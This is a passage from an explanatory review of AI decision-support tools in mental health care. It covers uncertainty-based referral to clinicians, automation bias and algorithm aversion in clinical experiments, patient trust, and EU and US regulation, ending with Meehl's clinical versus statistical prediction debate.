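Whether to add or subtract the uncertainties depends on what the clinician can find out. The labelling teams had only the hospital's notes. If a reviewer also has only those notes, another opinion on B or C may be no better than a guess, so subtracting makes sense. A psychologist who can interview the patient may be able to resolve what is unclear in the notes, which is a reason to add. A clinic could also give human disagreement a smaller weight, as Popat and Ive suggest when the model and the clinicians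 are not equally accurate.

### When uncertainty does not reveal errors

Referral works only if the model is more uncertain about the cases it gets wrong. Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*, comparing 17 ways of measuring uncertainty on five small sets of Russian texts, two for depression and three for anxiety. On their scale, 0 means referring the most uncertain cases works no better than referring cases at random, and 1 means the model refers its errors first.

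| Texts | Number | Using the model's confidence | Best of the 17 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays (depression) | 557 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Social media posts (depression) | 224 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Letters to a friend (anxiety) | 202 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Descriptions of a picture (anxiety) | 190 | −0.29 | 0.11 |
| Comments on the pandemic (anxiety) | 413 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The benefit is clear only for the essays. For the other four sets, even the best results varied widely when the researchers retrained the models, and picking the best of 17 methods after seeing the results inflates the figures. For the picture descriptions, 16 of the 17 methods did worse than random rejection, so a clinic using one of them would have sent clinicians the wrong cases. These figures are imprecise because the samples are small, but they are a reason to test an uncertainty score on local patients before using it for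 referral.

Leaving out hard cases can also make a model look more capable than it is. Geraci (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Psychiatric Clinical Trials*, explains that his company's tool abstains when it lacks enough information about a patient. In *Modular Meta-Evolutionary AI Architecture Enables Interpretable Stratification in Heterogeneous Clinical Trials*, a preprint about the tool, standard models had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.57 across all patients in three trials, two of them psychiatric. The tool had AUCs of up to about 1.0, but only among patients for whom its confidence was high. To compare them fairly, researchers would need to test both on the same patients and report how many the tool left out. Geraci presents abstention as a way to find subgroups in trials and doesn't describe referring the patients left out to clinicians.

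### How clinicians handle referred cases

Simulations of referral usually assume that clinicians handle a referred case as they would without software. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption with 259 American clinicians. The cases came from hospital medicine, not psychiatry. Each clinician decided whether patients with acute breathing problems needed treatment for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination of these.

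Every clinician assessed three cases alone and then six with the software. The software showed all its predictions to 125 randomly chosen clinicians. For the other 134, it withheld its wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, so this referral system was far better at finding errors than a real one would be. The table shows results for the conditions on which the software was wrong or deferred.

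| | Clinician alone | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed nearly all the extra unneeded treatment, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than when working alone. The difference in overall accuracy (62% versus 55%) could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant. Clinicians rated the cases as slightly harder when the software deferred.

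Clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to the other conditions. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision support and by 2 points among those who had. The experienced group included more physicians and older clinicians, so experience with decision support may not explain the difference.

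The same thing could happen in Anna's case. If the software displayed low probabilities for panic disorder and specific phobia but withheld those for depression and social phobia, a psychologist might assume that the two withheld diagnoses were unlikely. Withholding all four probabilities would avoid this, though Jabbour and colleagues did not test that design. To apply the cost rule, the clinic needs to know how often clinicians are wrong after a referral message, because they may be wrong more often then than when they work without software.

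The closest test in psychiatric care seems to be a programme at an outpatient hospital in Kingston, Ontario. In *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence and Online Psychotherapy Initiative*, Stephenson, Eadie and colleagues (2025) describe how 101 people on the waiting list explained their problems in their own words and filled in questionnaires. AI software then rated each case as mild, moderate, severe or inconclusive. Patients with an inconclusive result were to see a psychiatrist within a month. For comparison, a psychiatrist rated every case from the same information before seeing the software's ratings.

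The software found 15 cases inconclusive, and the psychiatrist could rate 12 of them. The software and the psychiatrist agreed on 69 of the other 86 cases (80%). In 12 of the 17 disagreements, the software rated the case as moderate and the psychiatrist rated it as severe. The target wait for a psychiatrist was three months for moderate cases and one month for severe ones. The software identified only 3 of the 18 cases that the psychiatrist rated as severe, so the option to call a case inconclusive did not catch the software's most serious errors.

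A stricter cutoff might have caught more of them. In a preliminary analysis, Stephenson and colleagues found that the software was right more than 90% of the time when its top suggestion had a probability above 40%, which was true of 65% of cases. If its overall accuracy was 71%, it could have been right in only about 37% of the rest. With a 40% cutoff, clinicians would have to review about a third of patients, but those reviews would be well worth the time.

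Waits in this part of the service fell from about seven months to two. But the programme had no control group and also gave patients online therapy while they waited, so the improvement can't be credited to the software alone. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the software. The study compared the software with only one psychiatrist, and another psychiatrist might have disputed those ratings.

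### Limited time and harder cases

The cost rule may refer more patients than staff can see. If it selects 40 patients and the psychologists have time for 20, the clinic has to raise the cutoff. Raising it from 25% to 45% has the same effect as increasing the cost of a review in the rule from 3 to 7. The higher cost reflects that each review now takes a place from another patient.

Staff also have to see patients whose predictions are certain. *Calibrated early-warning models with fairness auditing and selective prediction*, a study of students at risk of withdrawing from a course, contrasts withholding uncertain predictions with sending alerts for a fixed share of people at highest risk. In a crisis service, a patient with a predicted risk of 50% has the most uncertain prediction, but one with a predicted risk of 90% probably needs help sooner. A service that reviewed only uncertain cases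 would neglect the patients with the highest predicted risk.

Referral also leaves clinicians with a harder caseload. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* shows this with images of the digestive tract. When image resolution differed from that in the training data, the model was 68% accurate on all images and 85% accurate on the quarter it was most confident about. Most of the gain came from recognising normal images. Even in that quarter, the model detected only 61% of abnormalities, and most of the undetected abnormalities were in the images left for experts. Without this difference in resolution, the model classified every image in its most confident quarter correctly.

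Clinicians who receive only difficult cases may need more time for each one. Suppose that half of a clinic's 100 patients need 10 minutes each and half need 30. If the model handles the 10-minute patients, it removes 50% of the cases but only 25% of the work. The clinicians also lose the easy cases that gave them a break, and their error rate may rise above the 10% that the clinic measured on its old mix of patients.

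### Cases that always go to a clinician

Some patients should see a clinician no matter how certain the model's prediction is. The Danish psychologists wanted a check for suicide risk before PrISM sent anyone to an interview. In Kingston, staff directed people in an emergency to crisis services instead of enrolling them. If a patient's answers indicated high risk, a psychiatrist and a nurse received an alert and contacted the patient. *Artificial intelligence in the psychologist's toolkit*, a perspective article about one product, also recommends clear procedures for passing high-risk cases to a human.

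Referral rules should use facts about the patient rather than the model's uncertainty. A clinic could refer anyone who reports suicidal thoughts, anyone outside the group the developers built the tool for, and anyone who asks for a human assessment. A rule covering serious physical illness would refer a man on chemotherapy even if the model gave him a 95% probability of depression, a prediction too certain for an uncertainty-based rule to refer him.

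Fixed rules cover only the dangers someone has anticipated. To find others, clinicians can review a random sample of the cases the model answers. If the model answers 160 cases a week and clinicians check 5% of them, they review 80 in ten weeks. If the model were wrong about 10% of the cases it answered, they should find about 8 errors in that time. They could then look for what those patients have in common and add a rule for similar cases.

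## When clinicians follow wrong advice

When software advises on every patient, the clinician can correct only the mistakes they notice. If PrISM wrongly ranks depression first for Anna, the psychologist may still ask about her fear of meetings and correct the ranking, or may read the rest of her file as further evidence of depression.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too readily on a computer's output. It can lead a clinician to act on wrong advice, or to overlook a danger because the system gave no warning. A neurologist who sees no suicide alert, for example, may assume that somebody has checked the patient's risk.

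### How to measure overtrust

The strict test of overtrust compares the correct answers with the clinician's answers before and after the advice. Suppose a psychologist assesses 100 patients, each with either depression or social anxiety, and then sees the software's answers.

| First answers | Patients | Best response to the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 40 | Keep the answer |
| Only the psychologist right | 20 | Keep the answer |
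| Only the software right | 30 | Switch |
| Both wrong | 10 | Switch, but nothing on the screen suggests it |

Of the 100 patients, the psychologist is right about 60 and the software about 70. They disagree about 50, and the advice is likely to change the outcome only for those. Within these 50, the psychologist is right about 20 and the software about 30. If she switches to the software's answer in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she keeps 10 correct answers and corrects 15 wrong ones, for a total of 65. If she always recognises which answer is right, she reaches 90. The other 10 patients remain misdiagnosed because both answers are wrong in the same way.

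The general formula, for a psychologist who changes her answer only when the software disagrees, is:

final score = 40 + 20 × (share of wrong advice rejected) + 30 × (share of correct advice followed)

If a psychologist scores 60 on her own and the software scores 70, switching to its answer equally often whether it is right or wrong gives her a score between 60 and 70. Trusting the software more only moves her closer to 70. To score higher, she has to tell good advice from bad. If she follows 60% of the correct advice and rejects 60% of the wrong advice, she scores 70, the same as the software. At 70% for both, she scores 75.

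She can also do worse than she would alone. If she rejects only 20% of the wrong advice and follows only 40% of the correct advice, she scores 40 + 4 + 12, or 56. This can happen when the software's mistakes look plausible and its correct answers look surprising.

### Wrong advice about antidepressants

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, Translational Psychiatry, 2021) tested how wrong advice affects the choice of antidepressant. The participants were 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, who had typically prescribed these drugs for about ten years.

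Each clinician chose a drug for 17 written cases. The researchers created the cases by reusing five invented patients with new names and ages. Every patient had already tried one antidepressant without success and had a condition that made some alternatives less suitable.

Five cases came without advice. In the other 12, the screen highlighted one drug and listed the top five, with predictions of how likely the patient was to stay on each. The researchers wrote this advice themselves, without using a model, so that they could control when it was wrong. Each clinician received eight correct recommendations and four wrong ones. The researchers labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model so that participants would not form a general opinion of the software's accuracy.

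Five experts in psychiatric drugs established the right answers by rating 24 antidepressants for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). The most common rating became the drug's score. Correct recommendations had a score of 1 and wrong ones a score of 0. For a patient with heart disease related to high blood pressure, the wrong recommendation was venlafaxine, which can raise blood pressure.

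The clinicians' average score was 0.357 without advice and 0.356 with it. Someone who chose the highlighted drug every time would have scored 0.667. Correct advice raised the average to 0.384, a gain that could be due to chance. Wrong advice lowered it to 0.299, a statistically significant fall.

Wrong advice changed a roughly estimated 16% of decisions, and correct advice about 4%. This assumes that each clinician who followed wrong advice dropped from the average score to 0, and that each one who followed correct advice rose from the average to 1. The two effects cancelled out only because there were twice as many correct recommendations as wrong ones. Most clinicians seem to have ignored most of the advice, but it still did harm when it was wrong.

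The researchers also varied the explanation. Some recommendations had none, and others had a placebo, a sentence that mentioned the patient's diagnosis codes without explaining the recommendation. A third version highlighted four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction. The last listed prescribing rules that two experts had compiled, with reasons for and against particular drugs, such as preferring sedating drugs for patients who sleep badly.

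| Explanation | Average score with correct advice | Average score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four facts from the history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

The explanation made no significant difference when the advice was correct. But clinicians who saw the four facts with wrong advice scored significantly lower than they did without advice. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that clinicians relied more on this explanation because it was simple and contained less information than the prescribing rules. The results for the other explanations were too uncertain to establish which explanation is safest.

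The clinicians' confidence in their decisions hardly changed, averaging 3.67 on a five-point scale without advice, 3.65 with correct advice and 3.62 with wrong advice. They rated wrong advice only slightly less helpful than correct advice (3.40 against 3.52). Asking clinicians how confident they felt would therefore not have revealed the harm.

The study does not meet the strict test of overtrust because the clinicians did not choose a drug for each case before seeing the advice. Wrong advice lowered the quality of decisions on average, but the results do not identify which clinicians abandoned a good choice. The predicted chance of staying on the highlighted drug was always between 70% and 80%, whether the drug was right or wrong, so this number could not help clinicians spot an error. The experts who set the right answers all came from the northeastern United States, and specialists elsewhere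 might have rated some drugs differently.

### Doctors who changed their decisions

In *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment* (npj Mental Health Research, 2025), Ryan, Yang and colleagues recorded each doctor's judgement before showing them the advice. They recruited 420 American family doctors and internists by inviting a random sample of 10,000. Each doctor read about a 33-year-old woman with symptoms of either depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and rated whether she was a good candidate for an antidepressant or an ADHD assessment.

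The doctors then read a short or long description of an AI tool. Finally, they saw its recommendation, which the researchers assigned at random, and decided whether to prescribe or refer. The table uses "treatment" for both.

| Doctor's first view | Tool's advice | Changed the decision | Said they would have decided differently without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against treatment | Against treatment | 18.2% | 6.1% |
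| Against treatment | For treatment | 66.7% | 26.7% |
| For treatment | Against treatment | 21.6% | 26.5% |
| For treatment | For treatment | 4.6% | 6.8% |

Some doctors changed their decision even when the tool agreed with them. One reason may be that the first question asked for a rating and the last for a yes or no. Subtracting these changes gives a better estimate of the tool's effect. Among doctors who were initially against treatment, the share who changed their decision was 48.5 percentage points higher when the tool advised treatment than when it agreed with them. Among those who initially favoured treatment, the share was only 17 points higher when the tool advised against it.

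The same subtraction, applied to the doctors' own accounts, gives an influence of about 20 points in both directions, so relying on those accounts would have missed more than half of the effect of advice to treat. Ryan and colleagues think the doctors were either less aware of the tool's influence or less willing to admit it. They also suggest that doctors may fear legal liability if they decline a treatment the software recommended.

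A simpler explanation may be that the doctors responded to the stated certainty, which was always higher for advice to treat than for advice not to treat. That could be sensible. The study also had no correct answer, so a changed decision might have been an improvement. An ADHD assessment carries little risk, and a doctor who was unsure about one could reasonably treat the tool's advice as a reason to go ahead. The results show that advice can change decisions in mental health care, but not how often those changes were due to overtrust.

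### Accepting advice despite lower trust

A third experiment used cases with known correct answers but did not ask participants for their own judgement before showing them the advice. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) tested 59 nurses and 9 physicians on short cases from general medicine, not specifically mental health. ChatGPT drafted the cases and a physician checked them. Each participant saw 21 recommendations, 10 correct and 11 wrong, and accepted or rejected each one. After every case they learned whether the advice had been correct, and they gained or lost ten points.

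The participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations, or half. They rejected 112 of 680 correct ones, or 16%. These figures count 50 unrecorded answers as rejections. Excluding those answers, the participants accepted 52% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 13% of the correct ones.

The participants made the right choice 66% of the time. They would have been right 48% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation and 52% if they had rejected every one, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. They also reported less trust in wrong advice, by an average of 0.77 points on a seven-point scale after adjustment for other factors, yet they accepted half of the wrong advice. Because these are averages, they don't prove that the same person doubted a recommendation and accepted it anyway.

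The 50% rate is a poor guide to what would happen in a psychiatric clinic. Nurses don't usually make these diagnoses alone, and people who lack the knowledge to judge a recommendation have little basis for rejecting it. Some participants would have made the same mistake without the advice. A clinic is unlikely to buy software that is wrong more than half the time, but staff might check a more accurate tool's advice less carefully.

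### Why wrong advice persuades

People who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay too close to it, which is called anchoring. If the psychologist sees "depression, 55%" before opening Anna's file, she may start the interview with sleep and mood, end it before reaching Anna's fear of meetings, and so gather mostly evidence of depression. None of the three experiments compared advice given before a judgement with advice given after it, so they can't show how much anchoring contributes. Anchoring can't be the whole explanation, because Ryan's doctors changed their decisions after committing to a view.

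Time pressure makes it tempting to accept an answer without checking it, because a psychologist can agree with PrISM in seconds but needs several minutes to look for reasons why it might be wrong. Choudhury and colleagues gave half of their participants 45 seconds per case and the others no fixed limit. The group with the limit accepted 51% of the wrong advice, and the other group accepted 49%. However, the groups had different cases, and 45 seconds may be enough to check a short description, while a patient's full record takes longer.

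Plausible explanations can also make a wrong answer harder to reject, as in the case of the man on chemotherapy. A psychologist can confirm from Anna's file that she has low mood, poor sleep and few social contacts without checking whether these point to depression rather than social anxiety.

Clinicians in mental health also get little feedback on their mistakes. If 50% of patients improve on a well-chosen antidepressant and 40% on a poorly chosen one, a doctor who follows wrong advice for 20 patients can expect 8 to improve instead of 10. The doctor is unlikely to notice that difference over several months of appointments. If Anna recovers, the cause may be the drug, a new job or the passage of time. If she stops coming, her doctor may never learn what happened.

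### Remedies and their costs

A clinic can ask staff to record their own answer before the advice appears. The clinician can then compare the two, and the clinic can use the records to measure overtrust. But the doctors in Ryan's study recorded a view first, and two thirds of those who were against treatment still changed their decision when the tool recommended it. The study had no group that skipped this step, so the effect of recording a view first remains unknown.

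Writing down first answers at two minutes per case would take a psychologist with 40 referrals an extra 80 minutes. People may also cling to an answer once they have written it down. In the example of 100 patients, a psychologist who never changes her first answer scores 60, ten fewer than the software. A clinic could limit the extra time by requiring a first answer only where a mistake would do serious harm.

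The software could also show facts that count against its own recommendation. PrISM's screen already lists answers that count against a treatment. The closest evidence on whether this helps comes from the antidepressant experiment, where the prescribing rules included reasons to avoid a drug. When the advice was wrong, clinicians who saw the rules averaged 0.327, compared with 0.262 for those who saw the four facts. When the advice was correct, the scores were almost the same, so the rules apparently did not put clinicians off good recommendations. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the rules also differed from the four facts in other ways.

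Counter-evidence takes time to read, and somebody has to write the rules and keep them current. Neither counter-evidence nor a display of uncertainty can include facts missing from the software's inputs, such as Anna's fear of speaking up at school.

Teaching clinicians about AI in general may not be enough to stop them following wrong advice. Among Jacobs's participants, those with no familiarity with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who called themselves extremely familiar with it. The more familiar clinicians made slightly less accurate choices, although they rated the advice as more helpful. Participants rated their own familiarity, and the experiment didn't train them, so the result doesn't show what training would do. But it suggests that teaching clinicians to be sceptical could reduce overtrust while increasing undertrust.

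Information about the tool may not help much either. Ryan's doctors made similar decisions whether they read a short or a long description of it. Choudhury's participants got something closer to practical training, because they saw the right answer after every case, but the gap between their trust in correct and wrong advice did not clearly widen over the 21 cases. In an exploratory analysis, the gap was larger among participants with more than ten years of experience. Clinical knowledge may therefore matter more than knowledge of AI, but a sample of 68 is too small to settle this. Training that uses a tool's own past errors might work better, but it would take staff away from patients, and the clinic would have to update it whenever the model changed.

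An audit can show whether any of these measures work in a particular clinic. Counting overrides is easy but can mislead. Suppose a psychologist switches to the software's answer in 30 of the 50 disagreements. She scores 90 if all 30 switches are to correct answers, but 50 if 10 are to correct answers and 20 to wrong ones, even though her override rate is the same.

A useful audit must therefore include the psychologist's first answer, the advice, her final answer and an independent judgement of what was right. If a second clinician spends half an hour on each of the 100 patients, the audit takes 50 hours. Only 20 of them show whether the psychologist rejects wrong advice when her first answer was right. If she rejects it for 10 of the 20, her true rejection rate could plausibly be between about 30% and 70%. Reviewing only the 50 patients for whom her first answer and the advice disagreed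 would halve the work, but it would miss the 10 for whom both were wrong.

Record-keeping can change how clinicians respond to AI advice. Ryan and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which radiologists' readiness to defer to AI, even when it was wrong, depended on whether they expected the AI's result to be kept in the patient's file. If a clinic reviews only overrides, staff may find it safer to agree with the software. Also reviewing some cases where staff agreed would reduce that incentive.

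Some clinicians also worry that using decision support will erode their skills. *Primary care physicians' perceptions of artificial intelligence systems* reports this fear from a focus group of four doctors discussing adolescents' mental health. Their opinions are not evidence that skills decline. A clinic could test this by comparing how well its staff assess similar cases without advice before they start using a tool and a year or two later. Having staff record their own assessment of every patient before seeing the tool's advice would provide much of this data and keep them in practice.

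### What regulators require

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or override the output and to stop the system.

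Article 14 sets requirements for what the system must make possible. It doesn't limit how often clinicians may follow wrong advice or require them to record a judgement first. A provider could supply a warning about automation bias and an override button without showing that either one changes decisions.

Article 14 covers a decision support tool only if the tool counts as high-risk. According to the International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices*, this includes AI software that needs a conformity assessment by an outside body and is either a medical device or a safety component of one. The rules for such products don't apply until 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The rules for the high-risk uses listed separately in Annex III of the Act apply from 2 December 2027.

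Both dates are later than originally planned. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, attributes part of the difficulty to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. It also allows the Commission to limit particular requirements for products whose own safety law already gives equivalent protection, so the duties for medical software could change before 2028. The amendment weakened the rule on training as well. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it sufficiently, and now have to take measures to support that understanding.

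In the United States, the possibility of independent review helps to determine whether software counts as a medical device at all. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, explains an exemption that Congress created in 2016. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the guidance, lists the four conditions that software must meet:

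- It doesn't process medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

One of the FDA's examples resembles PETRUSHKA, the tool that ranks antidepressants for Anna. The software in the example suggests a treatment plan for people with cognitive impairment based on their diagnosis, other illnesses, age, sex and preferences. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if a professional reviews and finalises the plan. It is stricter about urgent predictions. It would not enforce the rules for software that estimates the risk of future heart problems from ordinary clinical data, but it would for software that predicts a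 heart problem within 24 hours. By analogy, a tool that predicts a suicide attempt within 24 hours would probably count as a device. A prediction of suicide risk over 30 days falls between the two heart examples.

JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that in January 2026 the FDA removed automation bias and time pressure from its test of whether software merely supports a decision. But the National Law Review notes that the agency still considers time pressure and the level of automation when it judges whether independent review is possible. The CITI Program, a training organisation, says the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the intended patients, the data behind the software, its test results and its known limits.

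Such an account could warn a psychologist that the developers had no data on people having chemotherapy, but it would not guarantee a good decision. The clinicians in Jacobs's study made their worst choices when they saw the facts behind a wrong recommendation, though those facts were meant to help them judge it. Software can meet a legal condition about access to its reasoning and still lead people who read that reasoning to trust it too much.

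Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, allows licensed professionals to use AI for administrative and supplementary support if they take full responsibility for its output. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan or recommendation only if the professional reviews and approves it. The Act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so these duties would apply to a psychologist who plans Anna's therapy but not to the doctor who chooses her antidepressant. The Act also doesn't specify how thorough the review must be. A psychologist who has already accepted the software's diagnosis could approve the plan in good faith without noticing that it treats the wrong condition.

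## When clinicians reject good advice, and when an override is right

A professional who must approve every recommendation can also reject a correct one. A psychologist who thinks software can't understand people may ignore PrISM even when it correctly ranks social phobia first for Anna. But if PrISM ranks depression first and Anna says something in the interview that casts doubt on that ranking, the psychologist may be right to overrule it. The clinic's records would show an override in both cases.

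### The same advice under two labels

Psychiatrists may value advice less simply because they believe it comes from software. Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues (2023), in *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, tested this with 83 Canadian psychiatrists, 48 of whom were still in training. They read clinical notes from four visits by a fictional patient with moderate depression and social anxiety disorder. After each set of notes, they saw charts of the patient's symptoms and medication, a summary of the notes and a treatment recommendation.

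All participants saw the same screens, but the researchers told 42 of them, chosen at random, that AI had produced the summaries and recommendations, and told the other 41 that Jane's own psychiatrist had written them.

Two of the four recommendations followed clinical guidelines. One was to continue a drug that was helping, and one was to add a medicine for its side effects. The other two contradicted the guidelines. At the second visit, for example, the advice was to lower the dose although Jane was still improving on it. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated how much they agreed with each recommendation and how confident they were that it was right for Jane. The table gives the average of the two ratings.

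| Recommendation | Credited to her psychiatrist | Credited to AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.61 | 3.13 | 0.48 |
| Wrong | 1.86 | 1.75 | 0.11 |

The gap was statistically significant for correct advice but not for wrong advice, and a direct test found no significant difference between the two gaps (p = 0.079). The abstract's claim that the AI label lowered ratings only when the advice was correct is therefore slightly too strong. Wrong advice also scored so close to the bottom of the scale that a label could hardly lower its rating further. Participants showed a similar preference when rating summaries of the notes, giving an average of 3.48 to those they credited to a psychiatrist and 3.07 to those they credited to AI, whether or not the summary contained the relevant details.

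Maslej and colleagues had expected psychiatrists to favour the AI, if anything. Still, whether a recommendation was correct mattered far more than its label. Across both groups, correct recommendations averaged 3.37 and wrong ones 1.80.

Part of the preference may be reasonable, because Jane's own psychiatrist has met her and may know things that are not in the notes. A fairer comparison would have used a psychiatrist who had read only the same notes. The participants also rated the advice without choosing a treatment, so the experiment can't show how many would have rejected a correct recommendation. Ratings are a poor substitute for decisions, because the clinicians in Jacobs's study rated wrong advice only slightly lower than correct advice, yet made worse decisions when they received it.

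Psychologists call this kind of bias algorithm aversion. *Algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports experiments in which people watched an algorithm make forecasts and then chose whether to rely on it. Those who had seen it make mistakes were less willing to use it, even if they had also seen it do better than a human forecaster. Something similar may have happened with Jane's case. All participants saw a wrong recommendation at the second visit before the correct one at the third, so Maslej and colleagues could not separate this effect from others.

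### What physicians object to

Doctors also have practical reasons for ignoring software. For *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, Stroud, Curtis and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 psychiatrists and 21 family doctors from one American health system about invented cases involving AI tools. Most were cautiously optimistic. The interviews took place between February and April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so opinions may have changed.

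One psychiatrist doubted that an algorithm would be as good as a person at recognising when it was failing a patient and a different approach was needed. The man on chemotherapy is an example. Other doctors worried about unreliable data, or about tools that disadvantage some groups of patients.

Some objections were about time and resources, not accuracy. A family doctor said that nobody could tick 60 boxes in a short appointment to find out whether a patient's symptoms looked more like anxiety or bipolar disorder. Another said that identifying patients at risk of suicide was no use to a doctor who had no counsellor to send them to. Counting every ignored recommendation as undertrust would misclassify such doctors, who might agree with the prediction but be unable to act on it. A more accurate model wouldn't change what they do, but a shorter form or another counsellor might.

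### Whether patients accept AI-supported decisions

Even if the clinician follows correct advice, the patient may reject the clinician's recommendation. Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, surveyed 1,185 American adults in June and July 2024. Participants imagined six medical decisions, including whether to have a psychiatric evaluation after a doctor found risk factors for depression. Each recommendation came from a doctor alone, a doctor with a risk calculator or a doctor with AI. The survey defined a risk calculator as a tool that uses simple mathematics and can easily explain its result, and AI as a program that learns from large amounts of data and can't always explain its rules.

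Across the six decisions, participants trusted the doctor alone most and the doctor with AI least. Compared with the doctor with a risk calculator, the odds of trusting rather than distrusting the recommendation were 35% higher for the doctor alone and 41% lower for the doctor with AI. For depression, 42.1% preferred the doctor alone, 40.0% the doctor with a risk calculator and 17.9% the doctor with AI.

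The difference was smaller when participants said what they would do. They were somewhat less likely to say they would follow advice from a doctor using AI than from a doctor using a risk calculator, but the estimates for a doctor using AI and a doctor working alone were close. Some people who say they distrust AI would apparently still take the doctor's advice.

The wording of the definitions may explain part of the result. PrISM adds up weighted questionnaire answers and can list those that counted most, so it arguably fits both the survey's description of a risk calculator and its description of AI. A psychologist could truthfully describe it to Anna as either, and she might react differently to each. The survey also used only imaginary decisions, and people who are depressed and have waited months for help might answer differently.

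*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two online experiments on how a doctor's use of AI affects trust. Members of the public in Germany imagined four visits to an eye doctor. In the first experiment, with 489 people, trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.28 out of 7 when the doctor used no AI, 5.37 when AI only highlighted features in the images, and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. Participants' willingness to follow the doctor's advice did not differ significantly.

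In open-ended answers, several participants said they would prefer the doctor to reach an opinion before looking at the AI's. A second experiment tested this order with 570 people. When the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together, participants trusted decisions supported by a suggested diagnosis about 0.6 points less than decisions supported by highlighted images. When the doctor judged the images first, the gap shrank to about 0.2 points and was no longer significant.

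Recording a judgement before seeing the advice might therefore reassure patients as well as help a clinic measure overtrust. The evidence is limited because the participants were about 25 years old on average and the researchers excluded many people who had not noticed how the doctor used AI. Real patients may not notice unless someone tells them. People might also object more strongly to a suggested diagnosis in mental health, because a psychologist interprets what Anna says about her own life, whereas eye doctors interpret images.

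### Clinical judgement against statistical prediction

Clinicians argued about whether to overrule formulas long before modern AI. In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical rules. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* describes the book as a review of twenty studies, on matters such as academic performance and parole violations, in which statistical methods consistently did better. Many clinical psychologists reacted with hostility and disbelief.

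If a formula predicts that a patient will relapse and the clinician predicts that she won't, somebody has to decide which prediction to act on. Some critics thought the contest between the two methods artificial, since a clinician can use both. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), an assessment of Meehl's work, credits him with establishing, against many objections, that the question of which to use was a real one.

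In 1996, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, by Grove and Meehl, returned to the comparison of clinical and mechanical prediction with 136 studies. The clinical method was informal human judgement, sometimes after a discussion with colleagues, and the mechanical method was an explicit procedure such as an equation. The mechanical method was almost always as good or better. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that it was about 10% more accurate on average and substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Clinicians did better in no more than 5% of the 136 studies, according to a later preface to Meehl's book, reproduced in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

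In many of the studies, neither method had a large advantage. The formula is still preferable in those cases if it costs less, but such results give no reason to think that clinicians who ignore it are harming their patients.

Recht (2025) argues in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that Meehl's result depends on three easily overlooked conditions: the possible outcomes are few, a machine can read the data, and researchers judge the predictions only by their average success. PrISM's task meets these conditions because it has four possible answers, uses questionnaires and is scored across many patients. The conditions do not hold for a conversation in which Anna explains what happened to her at school, and she cares about her own treatment, whatever the average.

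PrISM can't provide new evidence for Meehl's side, because its correct answers were the psychologists' own choices. To show that a formula beats clinicians, researchers need an outcome that neither the formula nor the clinicians decide, such as whether a patient relapses.

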